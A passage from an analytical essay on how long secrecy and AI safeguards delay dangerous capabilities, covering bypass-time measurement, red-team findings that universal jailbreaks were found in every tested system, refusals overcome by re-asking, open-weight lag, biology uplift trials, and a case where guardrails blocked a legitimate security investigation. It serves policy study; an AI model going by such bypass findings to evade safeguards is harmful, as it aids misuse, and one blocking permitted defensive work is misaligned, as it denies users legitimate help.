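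Other interpretations of the same citations give different estimates of the delay. One is that secrecy postpones every follow-on invention by the same amount. In that case, if inventions would otherwise arrive steadily, losing 41 percent of them during five years of secrecy means that each is about 25 months late. Another is that the missing inventions may be ones the program doesn't need, so losing them wouldn't delay it.

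| What the missing citations represent | Delay if 41 percent are missing | Delay if 29 percent are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress through 24 months of necessary research | 17 months | 10 months |
| The same inventions, all postponed during five years of secrecy | 25 months | 17 months |
| Inventions the program does not need | None | None |

The evidence suggests that secrecy did more than postpone inventions. If it had only delayed inventors, the number of missing citations should stop growing soon after the secrecy ends. In the study, it grew from 1.35 at about the time of publication to 2.48 five years later. Some of that growth could be the time people needed to read the patent and invent something, but some of the work probably never happened, and that loss cannot be measured as a delay.

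Companies also respond to secrecy differently from weapons programs. Gross found that firms whose inventions the government had often made secret were less likely to patent in the same field after the war. Some of them turned to other work, but a government that wants a bomb doesn't have that option. It has to work out any result it lacks, as Khariton's team would have done without the American drawings, and it can put more people on the problem. A fall in citations may therefore exaggerate the delay to a determined program.

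Counting all the follow-on work is also a misleading way to measure delay, because a program needs only one team to succeed. If secrecy discourages four of ten laboratories from working on a problem, total work falls by 40 percent. But the answer still arrives on the same day if the fastest laboratory is among the other six.

Some errors run in the opposite direction. Officials guarded the Manhattan Project's secrets far more closely than an ordinary radar patent, and a weapons program may have nowhere else to learn a particular fact. The studies of 1914 and of East Germany both found that the best information mattered much more than the rest. An average over hundreds of patents will therefore understate the value of the few best secrets and overstate the value of ordinary ones, and an analyst can't use it to determine which kind Fuchs delivered.

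Productivity is also hard to convert into years of delay. By the 2017 figures, East German productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year, and without espionage it would have been about 2 percent lower in 1989, which is less than a year and a half of growth. The published estimate of 13.3 percent corresponds to about nine years. Neither figure measures the delay to any particular product.

The Stasi's files contain dates for particular products. On 27 November 1986, the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked for samples of a one-megabit memory chip and documents on it, for delivery in 1987. Informants delivered chip technology between May and September 1988. To find how much time this saved, a historian would still need to know when Zeiss would have made the chip on its own, and whether its engineers were waiting for the designs or for something else, such as manufacturing equipment.

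Even if citations could be fully converted into research time, the patent data would still not show whether a program was waiting for its researchers, because they contain nothing like the Soviet reactor schedule.

Economists could estimate delay better by timing the first invention that builds on a given patent, instead of counting all of them. A change in American law is a suitable case. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018), in *Patent Publication And Technology Spillovers*, explain that from 29 November 2000 the Patent Office began publishing new applications after 18 months. Inventors could previously keep them secret until the patent was granted, which took about three and a half years on average, so the law removed about two years of secrecy. CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation* reports that patenting and research spending rose afterwards. If the first follow-on inventions also came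 sooner, the difference would be an estimate of the delay in months. It would probably be at most about two years for inventors who learned of an idea only from its publication.

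## How long AI safeguards hold up a determined user

After a company builds the first AI model able to do something dangerous, other companies soon release models that can do the same. Until then, the company can use safeguards to prevent misuse of its own model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering questions and answers, and banning people who keep making harmful requests.

Some people who expect such barriers to fail eventually still defend them as a way to gain time. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an adaptation buffer, the gap between when the most advanced models can first do something and when the ability is widely available. In that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

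Toner, who works on AI policy, thinks trying to close off a dangerous ability forever would fail. Training the best model costs more and more, but the cost of matching any older model falls quickly. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern in AI in 2025. According to its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

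Two quantities that researchers can observe limit how much time safeguards gain. Bypass time is the working time someone needs to get harmful help despite the safeguards. The open-weight lag is the time between an ability appearing in a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, and appearing in an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A person who wants to misuse a new ability can either get around the closed model's safeguards or wait for an open-weight model. If the bypass would take *b* days and the open-weight model is *L* days away, the safeguards delay that person's access by

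min(*b*, *L*)

The same safeguards can delay different people by very different amounts. If the same help becomes available without safeguards after five months, a skilled person who needs a week to get around them loses a week, while someone who would never manage it loses five months. Even a long delay in access may not delay the finished attack.

### How to measure bypass time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could measure the time it takes to bypass its safeguards and estimate how much that delay reduces risk. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is below a stated level. The developer and its numbers are hypothetical. The developer is concerned with novices who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks on an attempt to cause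 large-scale harm.

The developer first has specialists write a set of requests that represents the help such an attacker would want. Paid testers, called a red team, then try to get the model to fulfill them. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each tester, the developer plots the time spent getting around the safeguards against the number of requests fulfilled.

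Account bans need a separate test, because testers who keep losing their accounts would have little time left to look for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them, instead of banning them, and adds time to their totals. To find out how much time to add, it asks a second red team to get past the identity checks that stop banned users from opening new accounts. Experts then adjust this estimate for illegal methods that paid testers can't use. The developer then combines the testers' curves into one and extends it beyond the hours they worked.

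To turn hours into harm, Clymer and colleagues use this formula:

expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The chance that an attacker succeeds after investing time *t* is *p*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. Safeguards change only *p*. An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests of an unprotected model. If getting around the safeguards for those requests takes an extra *E*(*r*) days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success later:

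*p*<sub>safeguards</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>no safeguards</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

The developer calculates the expected harm with the safeguarded model and with no model. The difference is the harm that releasing the model would add.

As an invented example, suppose an attack needs 100 answers from an AI and attackers ask for two a day, so it takes 50 days without safeguards. Getting around the safeguards adds 40 days. Of ten people who start each year, six would keep going for 50 days but only two for 90. If everyone who lasts long enough succeeds, the safeguards cut successful attacks from six a year to two.

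AI safeguards work almost entirely by making people give up. Four attackers quit, and the two determined ones finish 40 days late. The benefit therefore depends mostly on *f*(*t*), the attackers' patience, which experts have to guess because no test of the model can measure it. A government like Stalin's would not have given up, so it resembles the two attackers who finish late.

### What testers have found

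Published tests usually report the time or money needed to find a universal jailbreak, rather than a full curve. A universal jailbreak is a general method that gets a model to answer harmful requests as if it had no safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute found one in every system it tested for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but finding them had become much harder for some models. For biological misuse, experts needed 40 times as long to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies said the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, which is evidently the same result.

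Safeguards protect some forbidden subjects better than others. Davies put the delay at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Safeguards also don't automatically improve as models get smarter. In AISI's data, a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted misuse. AISI thinks the differences usually come from how much effort and money companies put into their defenses, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

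The times for cyberattacks are similar. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for the later GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card (its report on the model's testing) by Penligent, a security vendor. OpenAI says it dealt with the particular attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

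The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated costs instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models under identical conditions and found that the price of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000. That price would deter many people, but it is less than half of the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues use to define a novice. It is also only the lowest price at which one team's attacks might have worked, and another team might find a cheaper attack.

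Seven hours is short compared with the rest of an attack. The shortest attempt that Clymer and colleagues consider takes two weeks, or about 80 working hours, and an attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once. Finding it would delay someone as skilled as AISI's experts by less than a tenth of that time, plus any time lost to bans. A novice working alone might need weeks or never succeed, and it is hard to predict which from the experts' times.

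### Whether testers resemble real attackers

Clymer and colleagues want testers to be more skilled than the attackers they stand in for, so that the measured times are more likely to be too short than too long. Their rules also let testers start with the easiest requests and see the score of every answer they submit. A real novice needs answers in a useful order and may not be able to tell which are correct.

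Testers may also try less hard than attackers. They can get bored, and those who own shares in the developer have a financial reason not to find attacks that could block a release. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose hiring people with no shares in the developer, paying bonuses for successful attacks and dropping the contractors who do worst. They also propose opening the test to the public and paying outsiders only for results.

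Paying testers well doesn't solve the problem that users far outnumber them. Suppose that anyone who spends a week looking for a universal jailbreak has a 1 percent chance of finding one. A team of ten testers would have just under a 10 percent chance of finding one in a week. But if a thousand people each spend a week looking after the release, at least one of them will almost certainly succeed.

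If that person publishes the method, everyone else can bypass the safeguards in the time it takes to copy it. Similarly, Khariton had Fuchs's drawings, so he had to check a design instead of finding one. The search for bypass methods is also getting easier to automate. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A closed model's developer can repair the weakness. The hypothetical developer in the safety case updates its model and filters every day, using jailbreaks it has detected, found online or bought on black markets. Clymer and colleagues also simulated a worse case, in which a universal jailbreak that the developer can't fix suddenly becomes available. With their example numbers, expected harm took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because attackers still needed time to use the model's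 help. The developer gives itself one month to respond, and can restrict access to the model if nothing else works.

Clymer and colleagues got the three months from what they call a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Their simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't tempt more people to try, which seems optimistic. They leave open the problem of attacks that take days instead of months, when a developer that needs a month to respond will be too late.

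### How far behind open-weight models are

Developers can't repair or withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after it published the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AISI met little resistance when it tested earlier open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

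Once an open-weight model matches a closed one at a dangerous task, the closed model's safeguards no longer keep that ability from anyone who can run the open one. The time the open-weight model takes to catch up is therefore the longest the safeguards can matter. The safeguards do not cause this lag, since open-weight developers might be just as far behind if closed models had no safeguards.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag between open-weight and closed models with an index of general ability that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and counted the days between them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

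Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model on that index in October 2026 was GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag | Counted up to |
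|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | The open-weight model's release |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 64 days | The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |

Part of the difference comes from the date on which the count ends. Raschka's lag grew from 64 days to 93 only because 29 days passed after the release of Kimi's weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four or five months after the closed models it roughly matched, and by mid-October those models were six or seven months old. The lag at release is the better measure of the delay that safeguards can cause, because attackers can use the open-weight model from that day.

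Even at release, the lag in cybersecurity was about twice as long as Raschka's general one. One likely reason is that a serious cyberattack takes many steps. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short, separate tasks but nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the same simulation, the US standards agency NIST found that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the gap more to unreliability over long operations than to a lack of basic knowledge. Someone who wants a model to carry out a whole attack may therefore have to wait longer than someone who only wants answers to questions.

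The estimated gap also depends on which tests and models are used. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Private tests may overestimate it, though, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside companies, whose errors can lower the scores. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, while Epoch's comparison included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users.

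For cybersecurity, the best current estimate of the lag at release is around five months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated attacks. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July, after shrinking from a range of six to ten months in 2025. It also warned in July that its cybersecurity results could not be applied to other abilities, so the lag for biological misuse could be quite different.

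Safeguards can delay access to each new ability until an open model matches it. By the time GLM-5.3 had caught up with the closed models from the spring, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were well ahead on the same index, with scores of 171. Safeguards on those two models could still delay access to abilities that GLM-5.3 lacked.

### Whether a few months is enough

Critics think a few months is too short to rely on. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, a think tank analysis, notes that Anthropic itself expected securing critical infrastructure might take years. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June 2026 that freely available models were so close to the closed model that there was little point in debating access to it. Toner partly agrees. She warns that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too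 hard, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking.

A delay of a few months can be enough for some defenses if people use the time. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders at first because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to a similar model.

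This is the best example so far of someone using an adaptation buffer, but 10,000 is the number of flaws found, not the number repaired on users' computers. The difference matters because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox repairs into working attacks before users received the update. Finding such flaws early helps defenders only if the updates also go out quickly.

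Restricting access to a model to stop attackers can also keep it from defenders. Joshua Saxe complained in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most defenders had no access to Mythos just as attackers were getting open-weight models nearly as good as the best closed ones. Safeguards can hinder defenders too. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in with GLM-5.2 after the guardrails on American models had blocked its requests. The 10,000 vulnerabilities should therefore be compared with the number defenders would have found if everyone had received Mythos at once, but nobody knows that number.

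Even a buffer that is too short can reduce the damage. If a defense takes twelve months to put in place and attackers get the ability after five, the exposed period is seven months instead of twelve, provided defenders start on the first day. Toner would start the buffer earlier by forecasting dangerous abilities before they appear, and end it later by delaying open releases somewhat. Some measures she suggests, such as stockpiling protective equipment, don't depend on AI and could begin before the buffer does.

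Five months is probably enough to fix a browser and get the update to most of its users, but probably too little to replace old equipment in a power grid or develop a universal flu vaccine, another of Toner's examples. Whether safeguards gain useful time therefore depends on which defense the time is for, and a developer that uses this argument should name that defense.

### Developers testing their own safeguards

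AI safeguards are easier to study than the secrecy around the Soviet bomb because testers can attack the same AI model with and without its safeguards. They can also repeat the test with new people, all before the model's public release. Historians cannot rerun the Soviet project without Fuchs's espionage, and even the Livermore experiment did not include such a comparison.

Much of the evidence about AI safeguards comes from companies with an interest in the result, just as much of the evidence about the Soviet bomb came from spies and physicists who argued over credit for it. A developer that wants to release a powerful model needs to believe, and to persuade others, that its safeguards work. Under the method of Clymer and colleagues, the developer would also organize the tests, and several of the most important inputs would be judgments by experts it would presumably choose.

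In Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and that the same attacks never worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The comparison favors Anthropic's product over a competitor's and supports its policy of keeping its models closed. The GLM-5.3 result is easy to believe, because AISI had little trouble getting past the safeguards on earlier open-weight models and anyone can download GLM-5.3 to check. FAR.AI's results for Claude Fable 5 give some independent support to the result for Anthropic's models. But resisting simple techniques is a low standard for a model that may face skilled attackers, and AISI, with more effort, has broken every system in its published tests.

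OpenAI's disclosure that outsiders broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round deserves more trust, because a company gains little by admitting this. Its claim that it then dealt with the reported attacks needs a separate test. AISI tried to run such a test on GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had updated the safeguards, but could not verify how well the final safeguards worked because of a configuration problem in the deployed version.

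AISI is more independent than the developers, but its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, so it depends on their continued cooperation. It is also part of a government that has an interest in reporting good news. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented the 40-fold increase in bypass time as one of the "huge strides" in safeguards. The increase came from comparing two models on one kind of misuse, and experts could still bypass the better model's safeguards in hours.

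## Whether blocked access to AI delays the finished attack

A safeguard can keep someone away from an AI model for months without delaying their attack. It causes a delay only if the attacker was waiting for the model's help. Someone who has no laboratory, for example, is stuck with or without the model's advice. Similarly, stolen drawings could bring the Soviet test forward only if the design work was holding it up.

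If a model doesn't make people any faster, taking it away can't delay them. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much AI help improves a person's success or speed at a task.

### A trial with 153 novices

The largest trial of this kind in a real biology laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and participants had to pick their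 materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The models in the trial ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The trial therefore measures how much the models helped, which is the most help that safeguards could have taken away.

The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did, and five of the 76 without it.

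| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded without AI | Ratio | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
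| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Every interval includes 1, which means no effect, but most of them are wide. For the core tasks, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of people to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. Actual success rates were much lower, and the researchers calculate that this left them only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. So the trial did not detect uplift on the core tasks, but it does not rule it out.

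After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large uplift from mid-2025 models unlikely and a moderate one quite possible. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are cumulative. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a small early lead can show up several times.

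The results on time bear more directly on delay. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average, with a confidence interval of one to eleven days, counting anyone who never succeeded as having taken the whole trial. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31 and half of the other group by day 45, a difference of two weeks between the medians. The groups did not clearly differ in how long they took to finish all three core tasks, but more than nine in ten people in each group never finished all three, so the trial could hardly have detected a difference.

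Even a real saving of six days on the cells might not produce a finished virus any sooner. The organizers supplied the DNA for the virus task, so participants could attempt it without assembling the DNA themselves. A group starting from scratch would need both the cells and the DNA. If the DNA took longer to assemble, as the success rates suggest, the group would still have to wait for it after the cells were ready.

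The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, much as the Nth Country Experiment left out producing plutonium. If those steps take the longest, faster laboratory work may save an attacker little time. AI might help with those steps too, but the trial did not test that.

### Why the result may not hold for late 2026

AI models had looked much more useful on written tests. In an account published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts on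 three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores.

The two studies are compatible because answering a question about biology is a different step from doing the experiment. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. But Zhang also found that the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Some of the uplift may be missing because people don't know how to use the models, which could change with practice.

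The usual explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Better models would make little difference if that were the only reason, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They examined participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem, finding that people with AI asked for materials sooner than the others but were no quicker to ask for the correct ones.

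If bad advice held people up, newer models may already have removed that obstacle. This is the main reason to doubt that the 2025 result applies to the models of late 2026. It doesn't prove that the result no longer holds, because a correct answer to a participant's question doesn't show that the participant would have finished the experiment.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written by scientists at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, goes further and argues that inexperience is a poor defense because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support. The researchers had expected beginners to find growing cells difficult because it relies on tacit skills, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. But both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource,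 which suggests that they needed to see some things done. SecureBio scientists also helped analyze the conversations, so the two articles are not independent. And the histories of state weapons programs, where trained staff failed for years, concern much harder work than growing cells.

The main obstacle to an attack could also change as laboratories become automated. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. Such laboratories reduce the practical skill their users need. But people built this one, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of its breakdowns, and its demonstrations did not involve cells or animals. Turner points out that the work does not show that a novice could do anything dangerous with the laboratory.

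The trial tested only novices. Someone trained in a related field may gain more from AI because they can recognize a bad answer and already know how to work in a laboratory, but they may also need AI less.

Even a large uplift in the laboratory might have a smaller effect on attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a repeat of the trial in which AI multiplied success by five, and they associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently thought that other obstacles, such as a lack of materials or willing attackers, would still stop many attempts. But their record on this subject is poor. According to Hong and colleagues, experts and forecasters had predicted success rates on the core tasks of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it.

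### From months of lag to months of delay

If researchers knew how much faster AI makes an attacker, they could work out how much a lag in access would delay the attack. The numbers in this example are invented.

A hypothetical group needs 12 months to prepare an attack unaided and 8 months with an AI model. Safeguards keep it from using a closed model, but an equally capable open-weight model comes out after 6 months. If the group works unaided until then, it has done half the work. The open model cuts the remaining half from 6 months to 4, so the group finishes after 10 months. Without the safeguards it would have finished after 8, so the 6-month wait for the open model delayed the attack by 2 months.

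With *U* for the months needed unaided, *A* for the months needed with AI and *L* for the lag, the delay is

*L* × (1 − *A*/*U*)

as long as *L* is no longer than *U*. Here that is 6 × (1 − 8/12), or 2 months. Even a lag of several years could buy this group no more than four months of delay, because it would finish unaided at month 12. If it can get around the safeguards before the open model appears, the bypass time takes the place of *L*.

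A group that can't start without AI loses the full six months. It begins at month 6 and finishes at month 14.

The formula assumes that AI speeds up every part of the work equally. AI could instead save all four months in the first half of the project, cutting that half from six months to two, or save them all in the second half. It could also speed up only a step that wasn't holding up the rest of the work, in which case the group takes 12 months with or without AI.

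| Illustrative case | AI from the start | AI from month 6 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up all the work equally | Month 8 | Month 10 | 2 months |
| AI speeds up only the first half | Month 8 | Month 12 | 4 months |
| AI speeds up only the second half | Month 8 | Month 8 | None |
| AI speeds up only a step with slack | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
| The group cannot start without AI | Month 8 | Month 14 | 6 months |

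In the first three rows, the group takes 12 months unaided and 8 with AI, and the lag is the same, but the delay ranges from nothing to four months. To distinguish these cases, an uplift trial would have to report which steps AI shortened, not just the total time saved. Hong and colleagues found signs that AI helped people get started and move through the early steps, so the second row may be the best guess for novices with mid-2025 models. The evidence is thin, though, and many of the trial's novices would not have finished at all.

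Safeguards can also make people give up, and an attack that never happens has no date to compare. Suppose ten such groups want to start on the same day. Six work unaided and finish at month 10, three wait for the open model and finish at month 14, and one abandons the plan. The nine that finish are late by an average of 3.3 months, but this average leaves out the attack that the safeguards prevented. Counting the attacks completed by a stated date is better. The safeguards reduce the count from ten to six at month 12 but only from ten to nine at month 14, so most of the benefit was temporary.

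A longer project also gives the police more time to discover it. If they had a 5 percent chance of catching a group in each month of work, a group that took eight months would have a 66 percent chance of finishing, and one that took ten months would have a 60 percent chance. A group that sat idle for six months and then worked for eight might be in no more danger than one that started immediately, because the police would have little to discover during the idle months.

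With many attackers, the date of the first attack depends on the fastest group. In the example, the safeguards delay the first attack by two months, however long the other groups take. If an eleventh group is skilled enough to finish in eight months without AI, the first attack comes at month 8 with or without the safeguards. The safeguards still reduce the number of attacks in the following months. That helps a hospital that can deal with one attack at a time, but not a government that needs its vaccine ready before the first attack.

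### Anthropic's six weeks

The same reasoning applies to measures that slow down AI developers, who also have critical paths. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

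The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. If better methods contribute most of the progress, the training run starts six weeks late but benefits from six more weeks of ideas, so a late start to pretraining would delay overall progress little. If progress had to wait for the new model, the overall delay could approach the full six weeks. The estimate therefore depends on an assumption about what limits progress most, as estimates of the Soviet bomb did.

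Like the Acheson–Lilienthal estimate, this one compares two histories that differ only in the measure being studied. But nobody will be able to check the estimated two or three days against events. Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one. That wait and everything Anthropic's competitors do will affect the same dates as the measure being studied.

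Lifland's group has a stake in the answer, because it wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible and a low estimate supports its view that Anthropic has done too little. In the group's favor, Lifland says that the model probably underestimates the delay slightly, and gives Anthropic more credit for the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept to that wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the model predicts that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because it benefits if its restraint looks significant. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

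The estimated delay also depends on whose capabilities it covers. If another company is about to build an equally dangerous model, a delay at Anthropic hardly changes when the first such model appears, though it may change how many companies have one.

### Moonshot's missing chips

The delay of open-weight models matters to attackers because it changes *L*. In November 2026 the US government began requiring licenses for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas access entirely.

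This is a forecast of what would happen if the rule worked completely. The next major model would come six months late and the one after that a year late, because the delays would add up. But a release is a poor milestone for measuring delay, because a company that releases models half as often might improve each one more. It might also find other chips or train more efficiently.

The report on Z.ai shows that the estimated delay depends on which milestone is used. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but did not. That month it released GLM-5.4, which has about a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models as large as GLM-5.5, which was still in development. If so, the company missed its date for GLM-5.5 but may not have fallen behind in what its models can do. Its original plan is also no better as a baseline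 than Stalin's deadline of January 1948, because companies are often late for internal reasons.

The two causes of Z.ai's delay are also hard to separate. One of the unnamed people partly blames the late model on American companies' safeguards against distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The same person says the chip rule could now push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* likewise describes the two measures as arriving together. The chip rule withholds computing power while the safeguards withhold information, so their effects are as easy to confuse as those of the ore purchases and the secrecy of the 1940s.

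Nobody can properly judge the interests of unnamed sources. People at a Chinese company might exaggerate the damage to win help from their government or to argue against the rule. They might also play it down to reassure investors, so a source who admits to trouble may be telling the truth. The press has also reported a possible gap of up to nine months between Chinese models and their competitors (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Part of that gap existed before the new rule, so the rule would not cause all of it.

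### How much distillation explains

Officials and insiders disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a US official as saying that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

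The argument resembles the one between the Soviet physicists and the intelligence veterans. The US government has accused Chinese companies of taking American work and is tightening its controls, so it has reason to emphasize how much they took. People close to the Chinese developers have reason to defend their own engineering. The two statements are compatible, since one factor among several can also be the largest, and neither includes an estimate in months.

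Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that distillation is common. In one project from 2024, university researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 training examples to improve a model made by Alibaba. But documents like these don't show how long developers would have taken without answers from American models.

Distillation and chips also affect each other's value. A developer can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it in training many times, so distillation is worth more to a company short of computing power, though the company still needs chips. As with Soviet secrets and ore, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between distillation and chips.

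This question is easier to test than the Soviet one. A developer could train the same model with and without the distilled answers, and measure how much more training the version without them needs to reach the same score. Chinese companies have probably run small versions of this test, because they need to know which data is worth buying, but they have little reason to publish the results.

### What to record now

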